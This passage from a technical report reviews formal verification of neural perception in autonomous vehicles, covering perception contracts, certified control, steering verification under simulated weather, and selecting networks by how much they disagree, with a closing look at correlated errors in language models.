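For every true state x, a perception contract gives a set M(x) of estimates the network is permitted to make. The contract must meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance requires the network's estimate to lie in M(x) in any lighting and weather within a stated range. Correctness requires the vehicle to stay safe for every choice of estimates from these sets. In the braking example, M(d) contains every distance up to d + 5. A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

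Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learn the contract from samples of true states and the network's estimates. They first fit the typical estimate for each state, then a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the samples. To be 99.9% confident that the true share is no more than one percentage point below the measured one, they need

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²)

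or about 34,500 samples. If the safety proof fails, their algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the environmental conditions in which the estimates are worst, and learns a new contract. It continues until the proof succeeds or it finds a group of starting positions from which the vehicle is bound to break the requirement.

They applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands using real perception code, under varying daylight and sun angles. The proof succeeded after 12 rounds, by which point the algorithm had removed much of the very dark and very bright range, along with a patch of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway's features. The aircraft stayed in its safe corridor in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but left it in 8 of 10 under the removed ones. The method found real weaknesses in the perception system that an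 engineer might not have thought to look for.

The proof assumes that every estimate lies within the contract, but only 92.4% of the samples did. In one of the 30 landings, the aircraft left the region computed in the proof, though it stayed inside the corridor. The simulations can't fill this gap because, by the formula for tests without an error, 30 safe landings show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten would fail.

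### Correcting the estimate during driving

A contract goes from the true state to the estimate, but a car on the road has only the estimate. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse the contract. For each estimate, they compute a set of states that could have produced it, choose the riskiest, and let the controller act as if the car were in that state. If the estimate is 100 m and could be off by 5 m, the controller would act on 95 m and brake. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly maps each perceived value to a likely error that the controller can compensate for.

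Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two main assumptions. The true state must always be in the computed set, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second assumption makes sense for braking but not always for steering. If the set contains positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from the edge in the riskier position could take the car over the other edge.

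They obtained the set from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries with the same estimate return different possible states. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. In the main experiment, the simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, using one network to detect vehicles and another to detect lanes. The combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios.

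| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Networks without correction | 9 |
| Networks with correction | 42 |

Without correction, the car was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. Correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe, and in those 33 the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to true states outside the computed set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

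Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. The amount of perception error a car can tolerate evidently depends a good deal on how it steers, which supports analysing the vehicle as a whole. However, the set did not contain the true state in about one test sample in eleven, so it was probably also wrong at times in the scenarios that ended safely. Those runs show that the car can sometimes stay safe even when the set is wrong, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

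### Certified Control

Both assumption synthesis and contracts still depend on the network's output. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) instead use a small checker that evaluates each proposed action from sensor data. But the checker also needs to interpret the scene. In snow, lidar beams reflect off the flakes. If the checker reacts to a few nearby reflections, it brakes for snow, but if it ignores them, it may miss a motorcycle. A program that can distinguish the two may be too complicated to verify.

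They solve this by making the main system send the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings as evidence. The sensor signs each reading so that the main system cannot alter it. To justify driving on, the main system removes the reflections it attributes to snow and submits the rest. The checker confirms that every remaining point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. The beam reached each point without hitting anything on the way, so no obstacle taller and wider than the permitted gaps can be closer than the stopping distance. If the main system mistakes an obstacle for snow and removes its points, this leaves a gap and the checker rejects the certificate.

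The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they made the main system wrongly discard the cables, the checker stopped the car. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system and its libraries, and the team proved it correct by hand. In the braking example, such a checker would make the 5 m bound unnecessary. Even if the network reported a lorry at 150 m when it was at 60 m, the main system could not produce reflections from the part of the lane that the lorry blocks.

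The guarantee depends on the sensors, the brakes and the low-level control. It does not cover tall, thin obstacles, and the checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Evidence from a camera is weaker, because a pixel does not show that the road is clear. For lane-keeping, the certificate contains the picture and the proposed lane boundaries, and the checker tests whether the boundaries are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with markings in the picture. In the missed bend at the start of this report, straight boundaries would not follow the curved markings, so the checker should reject them regardless of why the network made the error.

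On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, this checker caught several wrong lane boundaries. It also rejected frames in which the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Jackson and colleagues argue that these rejections only show how poor the evidence is, and that a designer willing to rely on faint lines can lower the checker's thresholds. The checker took 0.18 seconds per frame, which they consider too slow for production.

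### Whether the error bound generalises

Contracts and corrections require proof of a bound on the network's errors instead of proof that its answers are correct. A bound based on data from clear days may fail in fog for the same reason that the network does. Li and colleagues concede that their contracts make sense only if the conditions in use follow the distribution of the samples. Conformal error bounds have the same limitation. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write that nobody had investigated contracts or similar models under changed visual conditions. Certified Control avoids this problem for lidar because its evidence doesn't come from the network or the network's training data.

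Supporters can answer that the bound is still a much smaller claim than accuracy. In the braking example it covers only errors in one direction on one number, and engineers can measure it on any recording with known distances. They can also permit operation only in conditions where the proof succeeds, as Li and colleagues did. The car then has to recognise when it leaves those conditions, which is easy for daylight but harder for something nobody listed, such as dirt on the lens.

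Peper and colleagues propose to weaken the guarantee when its assumptions become doubtful. From recorded runs, they build a model that gives a range for each probability of a perception error, and compute the lowest probability of safe operation that these ranges allow. They then use recordings from a new environment to estimate how likely it is that the new probabilities fall within the old ranges. For instance, they might find a 90% probability that the model fits the new roads, and that at least 99% of drives are safe if it does. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting a single one that holds only if conditions are unchanged. But the method requires recordings from the new roads for which the true states are known.

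### The cost of a cautious fallback

A monitor that stops the vehicle whenever safety is in doubt will sometimes stop it when nothing is wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how often this would happen with TaxiNet, using error rates measured on 11,108 pictures. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly for the more accurate version. According to the rates in their appendix, when the aircraft is heading straight, the network classifies it as heading left in 30% of cases. At these rates, the monitor would stop an aircraft that starts on the centre line within its first two steering decisions in about 8% of runs.

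A car makes far more decisions than a taxiing aircraft, so even a very low rate of needless interventions adds up. A taxiing aircraft can usually just stop, but stopping on a motorway is dangerous. Jackson and colleagues regard emergency braking on a clear highway as unacceptable, and handing control to the driver as problematic because people's attention lapses. They also admit that their checker may block a safe action when a bug in the main system produces a bad certificate. They consider it reasonable to stop a car whose code has failed, but less so where the intervention carries its own risk.

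One remedy they suggest is to let evidence accumulate over several frames, so that a car does not stop because another vehicle briefly hides a lane line. Developers can use Păsăreanu and colleagues' calculation to find out before deployment how restrictive a monitor would be, and improve the network if the monitor would intervene too often. With a monitor in place, the network's accuracy determines how often the vehicle stops rather than whether it is safe, and ordinary testing can measure needless stops much sooner than fatal accidents. Miao and colleagues' correction avoids most of the disruption by making the car drive more cautiously instead of stopping. But the 2.8% delay is an average over the scenarios it rescued, and a wider set that also covered the 12 failures would probably slow the car down more.

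## Whether the requirement and the set of inputs can be written down

Every proof described so far starts from a requirement and a set of inputs expressed in numbers. In the safety argument of nn-dependability-kit, the corresponding assumption, A3, is that engineers can specify their domain knowledge formally. Whether A3 holds depends mostly on what the network receives as input.

### Picking a vehicle from ten boxes

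The adaptive-cruise-control network of Cheng and colleagues receives ten slots for boxes around detected vehicles, along with data about the lane. It returns the number of the slot that contains the vehicle to follow, or "no target vehicle", and it must never pick an empty slot. Suppose that each slot holds four numbers between 0 and 1, for the box's position (a, b), width w and height h, and that all four are 0 if the slot is empty. For slot 9, the input condition is then

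a₉ = b₉ = w₉ = h₉ = 0, and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 for every other input v

The network gives a score to each of its 11 possible answers, o₁ to o₁₀ for the slots and o₀ for "no target vehicle", and picks the highest. The risk condition is

o₉ ≥ oⱼ for every j from 0 to 10

Ten queries of this kind, one for each slot, cover the whole requirement. The toolbox's verifier accepts bounds and constraints in this form and proves the property in seconds. The other inputs may take any value in their range, so the proof holds for any number of vehicles in any arrangement, including impossible ones such as nine boxes in the same place. On the toolbox's project page, Cheng and colleagues name two common problems in verifying networks, scale and the unknown shape of the input set. They did not need to know the shape here, because the property holds even for the impossible arrangements.

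The requirement is easy to write because other modules have already found the vehicles and the edges of the lane in the picture. If the one that finds vehicles misses a motorcycle ahead, no slot contains the motorcycle and the cruise control will not follow it, even though the proven property still holds.

### Finding a pedestrian among pixels

"A pedestrian is in the picture" cannot be written as a single set of linear inequalities over pixel values. If two pictures satisfy such a set, so does their average, but the average of a picture with a pedestrian on the left kerb and one with a pedestrian on the right shows two half-transparent figures. Engineers could join many sets with "or", but a single step by the pedestrian changes thousands of pixel values, so they would need a separate set for practically every posture, coat and background. The detector is itself a very long formula over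 pixels for deciding whether a pedestrian is present, but engineers cannot use it as the requirement because it is what they want to check.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to formally specify a component whose task is to match human judgement. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, trace the difficulty to how engineers build such components. Formal methods traditionally assume that a system's design and implementation determine its functional properties, which is not true of machine-learning systems as a whole.

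A requirement on the network's answer can be simple even when the picture defies description. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, call it unrealistic to define lane markings by the colours of pixels, but easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane's centre, ŝ, is close to the true distance s:

|ŝ − s| ≤ r

This is a perception contract, as in the previous section. A network verifier cannot prove it, because s is a fact about the road and is not one of the network's inputs or outputs.

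### Small changes to a known picture

The usual substitute is to require that the network's answer stays nearly the same when a known picture changes slightly. If x₀ is the known picture and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the input condition is that every pixel of the changed picture x lies within ε of the same pixel in x₀. Researchers call the set of pictures that meet this condition a ball of radius ε around x₀. The risk condition is that the network's answer N(x) differs from N(x₀) by more than a tolerance δ. Both conditions are easy to state for any picture, and most of the camera queries in the 2026 competition have this form.

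A larger ball soon contains pictures that should get a different answer. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 0.7 and the asphalt 0.3. At dusk the whole scene is half as bright, so the marking falls to 0.35, and a ball that includes the dusk picture needs a radius of at least 0.35. But a radius of 0.2 is already enough for the marking and the asphalt to both become 0.5, which erases the marking. At 0.35 the ball also contains pictures in which the line runs somewhere else. A network that follows lane markings should change its answer for those pictures, so a verifier would correctly report that the property fails.

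A night scene requires a still larger ball, and most of the inputs in it are noise. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the solvers are adequate and that the difficulty in applying formal methods to driving is describing the disturbance. They used small images and modest networks, so their conclusion is more convincing for their own study than for a full perception network.

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a track from Lego road plates, took 385 pictures with a small robot car, and trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of the track from a greyscale picture of 112 by 112 pixels. They tried to verify only that the network's answer stays nearly the same within a small ball around an input picture, and they had trouble even when the ball was tiny.

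α,β-CROWN did not suit a network that returns coordinates instead of a class, at least without modification. The team also installed four older verifiers through a common interface. One returned "unknown" and the other three stopped with errors, in two cases because they did not support some of the network's operations. NNV did compute bounds. With ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, it placed the horizontal coordinate of the track's centre somewhere between 9 and 107. With ε = 0.01 the range was 1 to 112, which is the whole picture.

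They also trained a second network with an extra penalty for breaking the property. This network satisfied the property far more often in tests, but NNV's bounds for it were no tighter. Bukhari and colleagues think the wide bounds indicate that the network is sensitive to small changes. The bounds may equally reflect a coarse over-approximation, as with the intervals in the toy network. Newer tools might show which explanation is right, but they would not change the team's more general conclusion that engineers can usually specify such properties only around pictures they already have, so there is no real guarantee for unseen data.

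### One dial for the weather

The steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, published in September 2026, replaces the ball with a much narrower set. It contains only the blends, described earlier, of a clear and a degraded picture that the CARLA simulator renders from exactly the same position on the road:

x(s) = clear + s · (degraded − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The only unknown here is s, whereas a ball lets 7,056 colour values vary independently in a picture of 84 by 28 pixels, so the verifier can split the input range with little computation. The team cut the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and bounded the steering separately for each piece. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance. Splitting helped more than α-CROWN, a refined bounding method that took far longer and barely improved the bounds.

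The study used two roads, a highway loop and an urban main road with tighter corners. For each road, the team trained one network on clear pictures only and one on all four conditions (clear, fog, night and low sun). The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and those for the main road have 50,944 and 101,888. Each learned from a larger "teacher" network that the team did not verify. The networks only steer, and an ordinary controller holds the car at 32 km/h.

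### From lane width to steering tolerance

To judge a steering error, the team asked how large an error the car can absorb without leaving its lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m on each side. Suppose the steering angle is wrong by a small amount Δ for T seconds. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L turns away from its proper direction at a rate of vΔ/L. Its sideways speed therefore grows steadily, and after T seconds it has drifted by

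y = v²T²Δ / (2L)

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, a drift of 0.668 m corresponds to a steering error of 0.84°. The networks express steering as a fraction of the car's 70° limit, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

The tolerance depends strongly on speed, and at 100 km/h, with everything else unchanged, it would shrink to about a tenth of this value. It depends just as strongly on T, the time an error is assumed to last. The team fitted T on the highway, from the steering error at which laps began to go wrong, rather than deriving it from physics, and reused the same value on the main road.

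The team accepts a network for a given condition if its steering differs from its steering in the clear pictures by no more than 0.0120 on average across positions. This must hold for every choice of strengths, even if the strength varies between positions. The team first used the single worst position instead of the average, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly.

Testing this by sampling would be easier than the earlier figure of 10¹³³ combinations suggests. The largest possible average is the average of the largest shifts at each position, and these can be found separately. With ten strengths at each of the 133 positions, that takes 1,330 runs of the network. The proof's advantage over sampling is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

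### Verdicts and driven laps

The team drove three laps for each network in each condition. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the shift is zero by definition.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Driven laps | Furthest from lane centre | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | Cleared |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left lane | – | Rejected |
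| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | – | Rejected |
| Highway | All four | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.11 m | Cleared |
| Highway | All four | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.26 m | Cleared |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.16 m | Cleared |
| Main road | Clear only | Fog | Left lane | – | Rejected |
| Main road | Clear only | Night | Left lane | – | Rejected |
| Main road | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | – | Rejected |
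| Main road | All four | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | Rejected |
| Main road | All four | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | Rejected |
| Main road | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | Cleared |

The verifier's verdict matches the result of the laps in ten of twelve cases, and it never cleared a network that left its lane. The six highway matches are weaker evidence because the team chose T using highway laps. On the main road, where T was fixed beforehand, four of six match. One of these matches is very close, since the car used the whole 0.67 m in low sun.

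Both mismatches are on the cautious side. No single strength pushes the fully trained main-road network beyond the tolerance in fog or at night, but certain sequences of strengths do, reaching 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. The simulator applies the same weather to the whole road, so no lap could reproduce these sequences. Real fog comes in banks, but its density is unlikely to change every 14 m in whichever way pushes the steering furthest to one side.

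That network may also be hard to reproduce. The team trained sixteen more of the same kind and drove 83 laps with them under a stricter limit than the one in the table, and none passed. They rule out network size and image resolution as explanations and attribute the difference to the road, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway.

### Failures between the test conditions

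On the highway, no single intermediate strength was worse than the full condition. On the main road, the network trained only on clear pictures did worst at intermediate strengths. In fog, its average shift was 69% of the tolerance at full strength but 101% at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it reached the 187% reported earlier.

Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failed laps in fog and low sun to these intermediate peaks. But they drove all the laps at full strength, where the average shift was within the tolerance, so something else must have made the car leave its lane. The highway network that failed in low sun was apparently also within the tolerance at full strength.

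The averaging is one possible cause. If the steering is wrong by ten times the tolerance at five consecutive positions and correct at the other 128, the average error is 38% of the tolerance. The five positions take about eight seconds to drive, and an error of that size puts the car out of its lane in less than one second. Errors to the left and right can also cancel in the average. A network that misses one bend could therefore pass the test, although none of the twelve cases shows this happening. An average over about two seconds of driving would fit the formula for y better, but the positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so it would include only one or two of them.

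The fog result also depends on the exact value of T. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of T, so lowering T from 1.85 s to 1.84 s would reduce the peak from 101% of the tolerance to just under 100%. The low-sun peak, by contrast, stays above the tolerance for any T over about 1.35 s. The team reports that the highway verdicts hold over a wide range of T, including the 1.5 s that studies of human drivers give for reacting to a surprise, but makes no such claim for the main road. With T at 1.5 s, the sequences that led to the two mismatches would also fall within the tolerance.

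### Whether a blend resembles weather

A half-strength blend, which averages the clear and foggy pictures, is a realistic imitation of half-density fog close to the car but makes distant objects far too easy to see. In the standard physical model of fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. If full fog leaves a nearby marking with 81% of its contrast and a distant bend with 4%, fog half as dense leaves the square roots of these fractions, 90% and 20%. The blend leaves about 90% for the marking but 52% for the bend.

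The other conditions have the same problem. In the simulator, the car's headlights switch on when the sun goes below the horizon, so a half-strength night has half-bright headlights under a half-bright sky. As the real sun sinks, shadow edges move across the road, but in a blend they stay in place and only darken. The objection that large pixel balls contain pictures no camera can form therefore also applies to the blends, though to a much lesser degree. The low-sun failure at 60% strength may be a design fault or an effect of blending. Rendering conditions between clear and full strength, and driving the car in them, would help to show which, and Ghalan and colleagues plan to run such tests.

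The study first used the physical model to generate fog. This fog accounted for about 85% of the variation in brightness over the road in CARLA's own foggy pictures, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Evidently, two pictures that look alike to a person can produce different steering. The same may be true of CARLA's fog and real fog, but the study has no real pictures to check this.

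Real pictures would be difficult to use. The team considered a public collection that pairs bad-weather pictures with clear ones of the same places, but the pictures in each pair came from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene differ as well as the weather. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time, which a blend of two fixed pictures cannot represent. The method currently covers only conditions that a simulator can render identically twice from the same spot.

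### Which requirements engineers can write now

Requirements are easiest to write for networks whose inputs are already physical quantities. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a highway car with a neural controller never collides with neighbouring cars, however long the trip. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues describe how engineers split driver-assistance requirements into those for speed, such as keeping a suitable distance to the vehicle ahead, and those for steering. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues tried to verify several safety properties of a cruise-control network.

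Researchers have also built tools for this kind of requirement. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do, and demonstrated it on a simple car. Sasaki (2026) reports that this year's competition for systems with neural controllers included four tools and 12 benchmark problems.

Some requirements compare a network's outputs for two inputs instead of limiting its output for one. Seshia, Desai and colleagues include monotonicity in their survey, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, with the example that a higher income should never hurt a loan application. For cruise control, an equivalent requirement would be that a smaller gap to the vehicle ahead, with nothing else changed, never leads to more acceleration. A verifier can check this by analysing two copies of the network together, without anyone having to define the correct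 acceleration.

With raw sensor data, engineers mostly resort to considering small changes around chosen examples, even when the input is simpler than an image. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, including engineers from Audi, used distances measured along lidar rays and verified the agent around three chosen collision scenarios.

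Other requirements concern only the consistency of a network's outputs. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods that build traffic rules and physical laws into training, for instance so that the label for an object's type agrees with the label for its action. If a network labels an object as a traffic light and also as turning left, at least one label must be wrong, and a formula can express this without defining a traffic light. However, a network can miss a pedestrian and still be consistent. Bukhari and colleagues also found that building a rule into training does not guarantee that the network's outputs satisfy it.

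For pictures, the most promising route is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In their survey of specifications, Seshia and colleagues suppose that a renderer R turns a description z, such as the positions of cars and the shape of the road, into a picture R(z). They then require that similar descriptions lead to similar answers:

if z ≈ z′, then N(R(z)) ≈ N(R(z′))

In the steering study, z is a single number, and in the image generator from the 2026 competition it is five numbers. Both show that such requirements can be written and checked today when z consists of a few numbers. An engineer could also describe a bend by its radius, but the correct steering would then change with z, so the requirement would have to include a formula for the correct steering. Such a formula can be written for the course of a lane, because geometry determines it.

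Engineers can also specify the whole vehicle instead of the network, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend. The requirement for emergency braking is short:

always (if the car is moving, then distance to the nearest obstacle > D)

This formula needs no definition of a pedestrian, because anything the car could hit is an obstacle. But to prove it, engineers need either a model of the road, the camera and the network together, or one of the error bounds from the previous section. The survey of specifications also describes how to derive constraints on the network's inputs from a requirement on the vehicle, but these constraints only show where to search for counterexamples and are not a specification of the network.

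There is still no specification for the network that has to find the pedestrian. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal requirements over learned representations an open challenge, because existing logics refer to quantities such as position and speed, while perception networks work with internal values that have no such meaning. It proposes a logic for runtime monitors that refers to the internal values directly. A requirement in that logic would have the same weakness as the learned characterizers for road bends, because it cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the early layers have missed.

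## Whether agreement between networks is evidence of generalisation

A verifier can compare networks with each other even when nobody can write down the correct output. In 2023, Amir and colleagues proposed using such comparisons to find networks that generalise well. They train several networks on the same task, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then keep the networks whose outputs stay close together across a set of inputs that extends beyond the training range. Their method relies on the idea that wrong answers vary much more than correct ones, which they call the Karenina hypothesis after the first line of Tolstoy's novel. If this is true, independently trained networks will agree on an unfamiliar input mainly when they are right.

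### From disagreement to a score

Let N₁ and N₂ be two networks, Ψ the set of inputs, and d a measure of the distance between two outputs, such as |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|. The pairwise disagreement threshold is the smallest number α for which

d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ

To find the threshold, a program joins the two networks into one that passes the same input to both, and uses the verifier to check whether any x in Ψ makes the distance α or more. If the verifier finds such an x, the threshold is at least α, and if it proves that none exists, the threshold is lower. The engineer supplies an initial upper limit M, and each query halves the range in which the threshold can lie.

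Suppose N₁(x) = x and N₂(x) = 1.2x. They differ by at most 0.2 for inputs between 0 and 1, but by up to 2 for inputs between 0 and 10. If the training data covered only the first range, the networks would look nearly identical in tests, but widening the domain would expose the difference. With M = 5, the first query on the wider domain tests 2.5 and ends in a proof. The next two test 1.25 and 1.875 and produce counterexamples. The fourth tests 2.1875 and ends in a proof, so the threshold lies between 1.875 and 2.1875.

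A network's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with the k − 1 other networks in the group:

DS(Nᵢ) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ), summed over every j other than i

If a third network computes N₃(x) = 1.05x, the pairwise disagreement thresholds (PDTs) on the wider domain are 2 for N₁ and N₂, 0.5 for N₁ and N₃, and 1.5 for N₂ and N₃. The scores are 1.25 for N₁, 1.75 for N₂ and 1 for N₃. The algorithm removes the networks with the highest scores, usually the top quarter, and recalculates the scores among the rest. It repeats these steps until the scores are nearly equal or it reaches a set number of rounds. In this example it removes N₂ first.

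The algorithm never uses the correct answer, so the network it removed could be the worst one (if the correct answer is x) or the only correct one (if it is 1.2x). If there is a single correct answer, disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong. At x = 10, for example, the first two networks return 10 and 12, so at least one of them is off by 1 or more. Agreement does not prove that the networks are right, since two networks that always answer "straight on" have a threshold of zero.

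### Five benchmarks

In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) report results on five benchmarks, obtained with Marabou, a sound and complete verifier. They first discarded every network that did badly under training conditions, so that poor training could not explain later failures.

In Cartpole, a network moves a cart to balance a pole on it. The platform reached 2.4 units to either side of the centre during training, and the team extended it to 10 units for the comparison. All 16 networks had balanced the pole well on the short platform, but only 5 did so on the new stretches. The algorithm had no access to these results, yet after seven rounds it had removed all 11 poor networks and kept 3 of the 5 good ones.

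In Mountain Car, the exercise with the weak car in a valley, the team moved the goal further up the hill and started the car rolling away from it. Aurora, a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, had trained with starting rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the connection's capacity. The team tested it with rates of up to 8 times the capacity. The first four networks the algorithm removed were the four worst. The team repeated this with a second set of Aurora networks that had trained on longer runs.

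Only the fifth benchmark has labelled training data. A network receives ten numbers and must return the sum of the first two. The numbers ranged from −10 to 10 in training and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Networks | Good on new inputs | Kept | Chance that a random choice has no poor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 3 | 39% |
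| Aurora, short training | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Aurora, long training | 16 | 11 | 3 | 29% |
| Sums | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |

In every case the algorithm kept only good networks. Luck could easily explain the Mountain Car result, but it would produce five such results in a row only once in roughly 90,000 attempts. The sums are an easier test than they appear, because the team trained 50 networks but pooled only the five that did best and the five that did worst on the new inputs. This left out the middling networks, which are the hardest to sort.

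Since most of the Mountain Car networks were already good, the team also ran the algorithm on pools with fewer good ones. In pools of two good and four poor networks, the algorithm raised the chance of picking a good one from 33% to between 54% and 63%, depending on the rule for removing networks. An engineer picking from the survivors would still get a poor network more than a third of the time.

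Like other results from a verifier, a disagreement threshold holds regardless of how often each input occurs. The team tested the Aurora networks under two further distributions of conditions, and the selection still worked. But the link between low disagreement and good performance is only an empirical observation on these benchmarks.

### Whether the comparison needs a verifier

Verification is slow even for these networks, which have between 30 and 80 ReLU neurons each. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, and Cartpole took 48,000 queries, some of which may have run for hours. Amir and colleagues therefore tried replacing the verifier with a search that follows the slope of the outputs towards larger disagreement. This search can stop too early and underestimate the disagreement. The last column shows how many of three rules for removing networks left only good ones.

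| Benchmark and search | Pairs with the verifier's value | Value too low | Incomplete result | Rules that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training, one step | 70 | 50 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Aurora, short training, many steps | 104 | 16 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Aurora, long training, one step | 111 | 9 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Mountain Car, many steps | 38 | 35 | 47 | 0 of 3 |
| Cartpole, many steps | 56 | 61 | 3 | 0 of 3 |

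With the verifier, all three rules worked on every benchmark. The team concludes that verification is crucial to the method, but another of its experiments weakens this conclusion. When the team estimated the thresholds from just 1,000 random inputs, the algorithm kept only good networks on Cartpole, on the sums and on Aurora with long training, whichever rule it used. On the other two benchmarks, it sometimes kept poor ones. Random inputs did better than the gradient search on Cartpole, which suggests that the search was weak. The search apparently started only from the middle of the domain, and using many starting points might have improved it.

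The choice of distance measure also affects the result. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, the team compared two networks only on inputs where both push in the same direction. They found the largest difference for each direction and used the smaller of the two as the distance. This excludes inputs on which one network pushes left and the other right, although in a car this would be the most alarming kind of disagreement.

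### Shared blind spots

Training did not determine the right behaviour on the long Cartpole platform, and networks with different seeds behaved differently there. The motorway predictors of 2017 also differed widely despite sharing their training data. Comparing networks is a good way to find such gaps in training. But training data can lead every network to the same wrong answer. If the data contain many gentle bends and no tight ones, all 16 networks may steer too little in a tight bend, and retraining with a new seed would still leave tight bends out of the data.

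Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people independently write programs for the same task and the computer uses the answer that most of the programs give. Some engineers proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting an output as correct whenever the versions agreed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on a million random cases.

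Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They caution that they studied only one application, and that using several versions can still be useful even if it is less reliable than independence predicts.

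How much agreement between networks reduces the risk of error depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of inputs, so an answer on which they agree is almost certainly right. If the second network makes the same error on half of the inputs that the first gets wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.5% of inputs. Agreement then only halves the risk of an error, from 1% to about 0.5%.

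Recent studies have found that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of questions and 42% on another, about twice the baseline or more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of those questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Mistakes in the answer key could make correct models appear to share an error, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that this was not the main cause of the shared error on its own estimation questions.

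*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is worrying for a method that starts by selecting networks that already perform well. Agreement still carries some information. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining several models to write software made their failures less correlated, although reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

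These studies concern language models, which may share much of their training text but differ in design and developer. Networks that differ only in their random seed have more in common, so their errors probably overlap at least as much, but none of these studies measured that. There is also little theory to rely on, since *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) still describes bounds on the correlation of errors as desirable, even for simple models.

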